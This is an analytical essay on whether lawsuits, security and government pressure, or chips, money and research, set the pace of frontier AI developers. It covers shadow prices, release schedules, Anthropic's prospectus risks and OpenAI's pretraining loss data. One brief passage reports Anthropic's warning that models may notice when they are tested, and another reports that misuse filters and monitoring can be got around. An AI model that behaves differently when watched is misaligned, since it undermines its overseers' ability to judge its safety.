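# Will legal, security and political risks, rather than the difficulty of improving models, limit frontier AI developers?

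## What it means for something to limit an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their competitors include xAI and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Some observers think lawsuits, security failures and disputes with governments now limit these companies more than the difficulty of building better models does. Others think computing power, money and research progress still determine how fast the companies advance. Still others think the question has no clear answer, because legal and political trouble affects how fast models improve, and better models bring more of that trouble.

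Answering this question first requires a definition of "limit". A company can face a serious lawsuit and still release its next model on schedule. It can also lose a month to a problem unknown outside the company, such as a server room failing a security inspection.

### From chips to customers

The first possible limit is chips, which take time to get. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives rough estimates of the wait as of mid-2025. A developer could rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands took about half a year, building a data centre took one to two years, and building a new chip factory took four to five. These are typical times, and spending more can shorten them. For example, xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

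The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build and release a model. Staff first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a set of numbers called the model weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and earns rewards for success. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, and deploy it. They continue to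 monitor and update it for as long as people use it.

In practice these steps overlap, and outside pressure affects some more than others. Bengio and colleagues note that pre-training is especially sensitive to policies on access to chips and data, while data labelling is sensitive to wages and to rules on hiring contractors abroad. They also distinguish external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, where the company uses the system itself. A developer can therefore use a much better model internally than any it sells.

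### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A constraint is binding if relaxing it slightly would change the outcome. The shadow price of a constraint is the value of relaxing it by one unit. A constraint with slack, meaning room to spare, is not binding, so its shadow price is zero.

The standard illustrations come from factories. *Duality*, a chapter of Stanford course notes by Van Roy and Mason, describes a firm that makes cars and trucks and has limited capacity for car assembly, truck assembly, metal stamping and engine assembly. The most profitable plan is to make about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, for a profit of $77.3 million. That plan uses all the stamping and engine capacity but leaves more than half of the truck assembly line idle. One per cent more stamping capacity would add about $681,000 to profit, and one per cent more engine capacity about $92,000. More capacity for assembling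 cars or trucks would add nothing. So two constraints bind at once, and easing one adds about seven times as much profit as easing the other by the same percentage. These figures hold only for small changes. If the firm expands engine assembly far enough, that limit stops binding and truck assembly binds in its place.

Economists have applied the idea to poor countries. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues that a government should first fix the problem with the highest shadow price, which may not be the one that looks worst. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its firms see little worth investing in. Similarly, *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country, where abolishing the tax would help little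 because the country has hardly any aircraft industry. Hausmann and colleagues also warn that relaxing one limit can make another worse, sometimes enough to cause a net loss.

### A worked example

Limits on an AI developer are often most naturally measured in days. Suppose a company plans a new model. Its chips will be ready on day 60, and its secure training environment, the guarded and isolated machines on which it is willing to train, will be ready on day 90. Training takes 100 days. A 45-day internal test and a 30-day government review then start at the same time, and the company releases the model when both are over.

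Training needs the chips and the secure environment, so it starts on day 90 and ends on day 190. The test ends on day 235 and the review on day 220. Release falls on day 235:

release = max(60, 90) + 100 + max(45, 30) = 235

The secure environment, training and the internal test form the chain that determines this date, which project managers call the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities, which determines the earliest completion date. Activities off the path have what GAO calls total float, the time they can slip before the finish date moves. Here the chips have 30 days of float and the government review has 15.

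| Change to the plan | Release day | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 235 | 0 |
| Government review 10 days shorter | 235 | 0 |
| Chips 10 days sooner | 235 | 0 |
| Secure environment 10 days sooner | 225 | 10 |
| Training 10 days faster | 225 | 10 |
| Secure environment 10 days sooner and training 10 days faster | 215 | 20 |
| Internal test 20 days shorter | 220 | 15 |
| Secure environment 40 days sooner | 205 | 30 |
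| Government review 30 days longer | 250 | −15 |

Shortening the review would not bring the release forward, however much the company complains about it. Saving a day on either the secure environment or training would bring it forward by a day, so both constraints bind, each with a shadow price of one day. Security and the work of building the model are therefore both limits in this case, and neither can be called "the" limit. The shadow price also leaves out what it costs to save a day. Cutting ten days from the training run might take a fortune in extra chips, while cutting ten days from the secure environment might take a second shift of electricians.

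The last three rows show how quickly the limiting factor can change. If the secure environment is ready on day 60, the chips limit the release date as well, so finishing the security work even sooner would not bring the release forward. If the review grows from 30 days to 60, it becomes the longer of the two final steps, and the internal test could run longer without delaying the release. A government whose review had no effect on the release date last year can set the date this year by making the review a few weeks longer.

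When limits operate in parallel, the delays they cause also can't simply be added together. Removing the wait for chips alone would leave release at day 235, and removing the wait for the secure environment alone would bring it forward by 30 days. Removing both would bring it forward by 90 days, to day 145. No formula determines how much of that 90-day delay is due to security and how much to chips, so forecasters need a rule for attributing delays to causes before they start counting.

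### Which outcome, and what kind of effect

The schedule above ends at public release, but at least two other outcomes matter. One is capability inside the company. The trained model exists on day 190, and staff can use it from then on, including for research on its successor. The other is revenue, which usually follows release and has limits of its own. A developer needs chips to run a model for customers as well as to train it, and when chips run short, the developer may cap how much each customer can use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* discusses this kind of rate limit.

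A single event can hit one of these outcomes and miss the others. If the government review took a year, release would move from day 235 to day 555, and the model would still exist on day 190. One person could fairly call that a drastic intervention while another pointed out that it had not slowed the making of the model by an hour. (Over a longer period the lost sales might mean fewer chips for the next model, which is a large part of the case that these limits cannot be separated.)

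Effects also differ in kind. Some only add costs, as when a company pays for lawyers, guards or extra tests but keeps to its schedule. Others delay its plans. Others prohibit an outcome, for everyone or for some, as when a government forbids sales to one country or stops its own agencies from buying. Delay and prohibition can overlap. A ban lifted after three weeks is in effect a three-week delay, and a model delayed until a rival has released something better may lose most of its market.

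Shadow prices work well for analyzing delays but badly for prohibitions. A ban is often all or nothing, so relaxing it slightly has no clear meaning, even when the ban alone determines what a company does. For a ban, it makes more sense to ask what the company would have done, and when, if the ban had not existed.

### Risks and expenses that do not bind

A risk becomes a constraint when it changes what a company does, which can happen before the feared event. A developer that delays a model for a month because its lawyers expect a lawsuit has been constrained even if nobody sues, while one that gets the same advice and releases on schedule has not been constrained so far. The risk factors that companies must disclose before selling shares to the public are therefore weak evidence of constraints, because they list what could hurt the business and seldom what has changed its schedule.

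The size of a legal cost is also a poor guide to whether it limits a developer. Some legal costs are small relative to the company. The National Law Review reports that the heaviest duties in SB 53, California's AI safety law, fall on "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that combined revenue. Even a much larger expense may not limit a developer. Suppose that in the worked example a settlement drained the chip budget and the chips came 20 days late. Release would still fall on day 235. The expense would delay release only if money were already the limiting factor, or if the expense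 were large enough to make it one.

AI companies do not publish their schedules, so outsiders need another way to tell which limits bind. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US agency that funds growth projects in poorer countries, has often faced a similar problem. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* explains that a shortage binds only where supply is low and demand is strong. Little lending in a country, for example, may mean that banks have no money, or that nobody wants a loan because the roads are too bad to start a business. MCC therefore asks whether the missing thing is expensive, whether growth moves when its supply changes, whether people take on costs or risks to get round the shortage, and whether those who depend on it most do badly, as hippos do in a dry place where camels thrive. Usually only two or three constraints pass these tests.

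The tests carry over to AI fairly well. If government approval were the limit, we should expect developers to spend heavily to obtain it or avoid needing it, and those that need little of it to pull ahead of those that need a lot. The analogy is weaker in that MCC can compare thousands of firms, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. Rodrik adds that a constant cannot explain a change, so if a developer speeds up or slows down while its legal position stays the same, the law is probably not the reason.

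### The candidates

Legal exposure includes the damages, fines and court orders a developer could face, as well as its legal duties to report or to plan. A law can impose these duties without making developers liable for harm. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that SB 53 requires developers to plan for critical harms and report on them but does not make them liable for what others later do with a model. Developers must also publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new frontier model. This could in principle delay a launch, but a company that writes the report during a 45-day test will not need extra time for it.

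Account security is a developer's control over who holds accounts, whether those accounts are genuine, and what their holders do with the models. It covers fraud, misuse, and copying by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from the best systems. They add that distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to copy. It therefore directly harms the lead and revenue of the developer whose model is copied. Protecting model weights from theft is separate from account security and can apply earlier, from the start of training, as the secure environment does in the worked example.

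Government relations covers a developer's dealings with states as regulators, customers, and authorities that control exports and can restrict who the developer can sell to. It overlaps with legal exposure, but a government can hurt a company without a lawsuit or fine, for instance by cancelling a contract.

Capability is the rival to all of these limits, and the word has two uses in this debate. It can mean what a developer's best model can do. When people call it a limit, it is shorthand for whatever makes a better model hard to build: too few chips, too little electricity or data, not enough money, or unsolved research problems. Computing power is the most plausible limit among these, partly because research also depends on it. Epoch AI argues that a developer short of chips runs fewer or smaller experiments and so finds fewer improvements in method. *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck*,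 from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), puts this more strongly: "Compute is the binding constraint on frontier capability".

But the measures CEPA proposes to relieve the shortage of computing power include energy permits and export controls, and governments decide both. Epoch AI notes that US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. When a data centre can't be built because it lacks a permit, the researchers waiting for it see a shortage of computing power where the permit applicants see a political problem.

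## The case that law, security and politics now set the pace

The view that law, security and politics now hold back frontier developers more than research does rests on four premises:

1. Models are improving quickly, and developers have little doubt about what to do next to improve them.
2. Better models can do more harm.
3. The potential for harm, together with the strategic value of the models, attracts governments, lawsuits and thieves.
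4. A government order, a court ruling or a security breach can stop a company faster than a technical setback can.

Someone who accepts all four points will expect orders, lawsuits and security problems to be the usual reasons frontier developers fall short of their plans in the next few years.

All four premises are empirical. The first holds if capability keeps rising and forecasts of it are seldom badly wrong. The second is close to true by definition, since a model that can find flaws in software can also find them for an attacker. But whether harm grows depends on how well safeguards keep up, and only incidents and tests can show that. The third is a claim about how institutions behave. The fourth compares two kinds of delay, and anyone with dates for enough delays of each kind could check it.

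The premises don't cover how often such stoppages happen or how long they last. An order that halts a company in an afternoon hardly matters if it comes once a decade or lapses in a day. The premises also don't show that technical work has stopped taking time. In the worked example above, training delays release by 100 days, even though nobody doubts that it will finish. So the view explains why models miss their planned release dates better than it explains their total development time.

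### Who holds which part

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in August 2026 that the company expects "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." OpenAI had just paused some of its reinforcement learning, and Altman described model progress as "extremely rapid", which is the first premise of this case. He added that OpenAI would act alone until the whole field agreed on safety standards. By his account, the company held itself back because it does not yet trust its models or the systems it trains them in. This supports the claim that security concerns limit developers, but it is almost no evidence that courts or governments do. Altman has an interest in making OpenAI look careful, so the pause is better evidence than his prediction.

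The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, makes the fullest case for the third premise. He argues that modern states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, then took over each new technology that threatened their monopoly on force, from tanks to supercomputers. He expects them to do the same with frontier AI. The printing press escaped control because states were weak then. States are much stronger now, and they have ways to control AI because it depends on big data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill. Leicht concedes that governments failed to lock down encryption, which he says was hard to take hold of.

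Leicht expects government control to arrive in stages. In the early stage, which he thinks the United States is in now, officials have no clear legal authority over releases, but developers consult them anyway for fear of something worse. In the middle stage, the National Security Agency decides which models count as a security matter, and the government sees those models about four weeks before release. Officials could then delay a release without banning it, by dragging out an evaluation or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. In the late stage, a president could use export and defence-production law to turn a private developer into something close to a government body.

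Much of what Leicht describes in the middle stage is delay in small amounts, which outsiders will struggle to detect.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* (2026) two days after the June 2026 export order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market. He called the order a "one-way door" and "the new normal", and predicted that releases would be "judged on vibes by an executive branch with minimal technical talent". But he partly blames Anthropic. He thinks that without years of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, this style of government would have arrived 6 to 12 months later. He still thinks people exaggerate the risks, though by less than before. If he is right, governments react partly to what companies say about their models, not only to what the models can do, so political limits could tighten or ease with no change in the technology.

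Both writers are mostly concerned with who gets to use models, but *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes how politics could slow the development of new ones. Its author, the blogger jhallard, spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer. The essay extends Anthropic's February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon into an invented scenario. The government first demands an existing model without its usage restrictions, then the newest model, then a version retrained to stop refusing military requests. The company delivers that version but takes twice as long as usual, because staff no longer work late and spend more time documenting their work to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave. Investors begin to worry that the government could requisition the company's technology, so raising money gets harder, and chip contracts signed in expectation of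 that money start to look unsafe. All this happens before the government seizes any chips. It then rescues the company with loan guarantees in exchange for board seats and classified work, and ends up controlling a developer that has fallen behind.

Events have since tested one link in this chain, the loss of investors. Anthropic went public in November 2026, after both the Pentagon dispute and the export order. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) puts its valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion. Investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available (Bloomberg Law, *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). The disputes may have lowered the price, but they did not leave Anthropic short of investors.

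jhallard rejects the first premise, arguing that nobody has a formula for building a leading model. On this account, results depend on lucky guesses about training settings and on a few researchers who are very hard to replace, and Meta hired some of the best for tens of millions of dollars each without catching up. Coercion does so much damage in the scenario because it disturbs people whose work nobody could write down. Politics can therefore matter even without the first premise, since a developer that is unsure of its next step may suffer more from government pressure than one that is sure.

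None of these four people wants the government in charge. Altman endorses waiting for safety, but as OpenAI's own decision. Leicht, who calls his position "optimistic fatalism", takes the security risks seriously but would accept much more misuse if more of the world could use the best models. He wants Congress, civilian agencies and outside evaluators to share whatever power the state acquires. Lambert writes of "dread", and jhallard expects coercion to defeat itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to welcoming a slower pace, and has called on the industry to slow down, according to a Reuters story in Mint. Leicht and Lambert dislike what they predict, so wishful thinking is unlikely, although people also overestimate the things they fear.

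### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it is a more careful statement than a post on X. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic listed government actions that had already happened. Mint reports that these included the president's February order that federal agencies stop using its models, the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation, and the June export restrictions, which led the company to disable two models for all customers. Government agencies provide less than 1% of its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company worries more that official hostility could lead commercial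 customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra contractual protection. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

Anthropic also warned that it could be "selectively targeted" for its public positions on AI policy through investigations, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its staff. It gave no evidence that any such action had begun. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, the government approved 219 people for the company's H-1B skilled-worker visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Anthropic now employs about 5,300 people, so its direct exposure through this visa looks small, but a few of the visa holders may be hard to replace.

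Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* argues that politics will cause Anthropic more trouble in the near future than anything else on the list. One reason is the campaign against data centres. By August 2026, nearly 8% of video campaign advertisements mentioned them, up from 1% a year earlier.

Anthropic named hostile states and its own insiders as theft risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors someone might take a job there under a false identity to reach secret information, or outsiders might pressure existing staff. Anthropic also conceded that people can get round the filters and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse, and that staff could switch these off by accident. NDTV Profit reports that it cited a case from September 2025, when it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using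 its coding tool against roughly 30 targets and breaking into a few of them.

Anthropic's warnings about its own models come closest to Altman's prediction. It told investors that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. One reason is that models may notice when somebody is testing them, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in a draft described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Altman's answer is to wait. Anthropic described the opposite case, in which development outruns the safety work and leads to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes the document to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve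 AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. His reading suggests that Anthropic still thinks capability decides which company wins.

### Harm that nobody will insure

Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The article includes a warning that insurance for some AI liabilities may be unavailable at any reasonable price.

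Insurers make money by pooling losses that happen independently. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of an AI system. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than 20 firms will claim in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $200 million in capital is fairly safe. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and a single flaw causes all their losses at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The insurer would need fifty times as much capital to cover the same average loss.

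Insurers also have few past losses to learn from, and they do not agree on what counts as AI. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a model the customer has declared in advance, and others that exclude any system the customer cannot explain. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states. The National Law Review points out that insurance against cyberattacks followed a similar path. Older policies covered these losses without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them, and eventually a separate market developed. The same could happen for AI losses that are severe but limited, such as those from an agent making unauthorised payments. It is much less likely for catastrophes, because someone would have to hold enough capital to cover the losses.

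AI developers' existing insurance cover is small. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic had agreed to pay in a single settlement. Both companies considered using investors' money in place of insurance.

None of this has visibly slowed either company, and it may never do so. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so victims of a catastrophe would bear any losses beyond that, and shareholders have little extra reason for caution about them. The lack of insurance would hold the companies back if lenders, large customers or a law required cover that nobody sells. Bloomberg Law already suggests that businesses consider insurance requirements in their contracts with AI vendors.

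### Is the list just routine?

Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News. Investors who lose money may sue over a danger the company left out, but will find it much harder to sue over one it disclosed. Lawyers therefore have little reason to leave anything out, and the length of the list reflects caution as much as danger. Mowshowitz calls most of Anthropic's document boilerplate. He also thinks the company plays down the danger because it wants to sound normal, mentioning extinction briefly and treating misbehaving models as an ordinary engineering problem.

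The obvious comparison is with other AI developers, but OpenAI's prospectus is still secret. It filed a draft confidentially in May 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, and Altman has ruled out a listing this year. The nearest substitute is a document OpenAI gave investors in a funding round. According to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*, the document covered dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power, a possible chip shortage, a conflict that could shut down the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and lawsuits, including several over suicides. An OpenAI spokesperson called the Microsoft warning a standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years.

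SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. About 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus (14%) cover risks, compared with 28% in Anthropic's. SpaceX named the EU's AI Act and the California and New York AI laws as risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also warned that inquiries into sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. SpaceX's warning about its relations with the US government, though, was the usual one for a contractor, that it might lose government business.

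Two of the warnings in Anthropic's list are therefore unusual. It tells investors that its kind of product could end humanity, which few other companies, if any, have done, but this tells us little about schedules. It also expects a dispute with the government to hurt sales to other customers. This matters more here because an official order had already made Anthropic withdraw products. SpaceX's remark about lost markets is useful for the same reason.

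The same list of risk factors also supports the opposite view. Anthropic told investors that without enough computing power it might be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers, and it warned about TSMC, as OpenAI did. A risk's appearance on the list is therefore not enough to show that it limits Anthropic.

### What would have to be observed

If law, security and politics now set the pace, the gap between the day a developer judges a model ready and the day customers get it should grow. During that gap, the developer should already have the chips to run the model and be waiting for an official, a court or its own security staff. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit how Anthropic sells its most capable models.

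That would support the view only for the release of models. For the view to hold for capability inside the company, legal, political or security problems would have to delay or stop training, and cause longer delays than failed training runs and late chips do. A developer that suddenly received more chips would also have to gain little from them.

If this view is right, developers on good terms with Washington should also gain on rivals that have similar chips and staff but worse relations. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. In early 2026, jhallard put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months. A shrinking lead would fit this view, but it would be weak evidence on its own, because the gap also depends on how much Chinese developers distil American models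 and how much trouble they have buying the best chips.

Leicht makes the prediction that is clearest to test. He writes that no sane developer will ever again simply release a frontier model, meaning without involving the government first. If an American developer does this and faces no consequences, Leicht is wrong about the early stage, and the later stages become harder to believe.

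## The case that computing power, money and research progress still set the pace

A developer that has to consult officials before a release must still build the model first, which takes chips, electricity, money and ideas. Some observers think shortages of these are the main limit on frontier developers. They expect that a company with more of any of them would have better models sooner, while settling all its lawsuits and resolving its disputes with the US government would do little more than lower its legal bills and allow a few earlier launches.

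Anthropic takes this view, at least when it explains its spending. In a confidential draft of its prospectus, it told investors that the supply of advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips has an obvious reason to write this. Still, its computing costs far exceed its known legal costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of extra computing capacity at short notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, which is more than three times the $1.5 billion settlement mentioned above. But high spending on computing doesn't prove that computing limits developers, so the case depends on what happens when they get more chips or better ideas.

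### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. A model reads the code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

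loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model with which OpenAI began solving major open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, plots OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but would take just under one at the later rate.

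The second line covers less than a year and only a few models, so one unusual model could change its slope a lot. OpenAI also tested on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might affect the scores. That change came well before 2026, so it is more likely to have distorted the earlier slope than to have produced the break. The models are also plotted by release date, so if a government review or a safety test delays one by two months, its point moves two months to the right even though OpenAI built it no more slowly.

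OpenAI attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of this explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then succeeded in about March 2026 with a model nicknamed Spud, and could then use chips it already had to try its backlog of ideas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The timing fits, because five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely right, only that an alternative would have to be more convincing.

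Both accounts support the view that chips and research set the pace. When OpenAI relaxed these two limits, its loss fell faster. If gw is right, an unsolved technical problem also delayed OpenAI's pretraining for about two years, far longer than the four weeks of government access that Leicht describes.

But OpenAI's models kept getting better during those two years, by another route. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for OpenAI:

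| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 has the best loss but only the third-best score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI may even have neglected pretraining on purpose, because each extra chip improved its models more in reinforcement learning. If so, the flat stretch in its loss curve reflects a choice about where to use scarce chips and is much less of a failure than gw supposes.

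Research progress can also mean better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trains small models with different combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and attributes most of the gain to the data. The largest of these models used about 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the 10^26 at which California's heaviest duties begin, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does hold, a court ruling on which texts developers may use could slow research directly.

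### Have capabilities accelerated too?

Lower loss matters only if the finished models can do more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether progress had sped up on four measures: indexes of general capability and mathematical ability, the WeirdML programming problems, and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

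Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then extended the record by one observation and repeated the test. For every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

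The WeirdML benchmark showed no speed-up in progress. It allows a model only five attempts at a working program and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The benchmarks that did show a speed-up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models may therefore still be hard to improve at work that can't be checked automatically.

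Drawing on records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is messier than any benchmark and that models manage much shorter tasks in it than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. If he is right, plenty of technical difficulty remains, although he had little comparable data from Anthropic.

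METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against the view that chips are the limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close chips came to being one.

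The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 with reasoning models and Anthropic's in late 2025. If a technique is spreading from one company to another, each gets a single boost, after which more progress takes more chips and new ideas. If AI is doing the research, it could keep supplying ideas, and progress would then be limited by the chips needed to test them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it is getting harder to measure which of these is happening.

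### Why fast progress cuts both ways

OpenAI's loss fell much faster in the year of the export order and the company's training pause than in the previous four years. Legal, security and political trouble has therefore not stopped developers from building better models. It may have slowed them, since nobody can observe how far the loss would have fallen without it.

This evidence of rapid improvement does not show whether the difficulty of improving models is holding developers back. A car travelling at 200 kilometres an hour is still limited by its engine if a bigger engine would make it go faster. Similarly, developers are still limited by the difficulty of improving models if more chips or better ideas would have produced even faster progress, and OpenAI's explanation of its own speed-up suggests that they would.

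The objection is stronger against the narrower claim that technical difficulty determines when products are released. When a company's research goes faster than planned, technical difficulty is a poor explanation for a late product. Fast progress is therefore better evidence that computing power, money and research set the pace of capability inside the company than that they set release dates.

### What Anthropic spends and has promised to spend

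In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that $2.38 billion of that spending went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

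The final training run of any one model probably takes a small share of the $5.93 billion. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $210 million, less than 4% of the total. Most of the rest presumably goes on experiments, abandoned runs and the work that Claude does for Anthropic's own staff. A shortage of chips would therefore tend to reduce the number of experiments before it delayed a final training run.

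Anthropic has also signed contracts for far more computing than it uses now. Totals from $518 billion to $807 billion have circulated, mainly because people counted different deals on different dates. The $518 billion comes from Reuters, which saw the confidential draft in September and counted six partners. Tom's Hardware added up all the deals with stated or estimated values in the public prospectus of 26 October and got $782–807 billion. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion. The figures for individual deals explain the whole gap:

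| What the total includes | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD, as of the September draft | 518 |
| Increases in the Google, Microsoft and xAI deals by late October | +53 |
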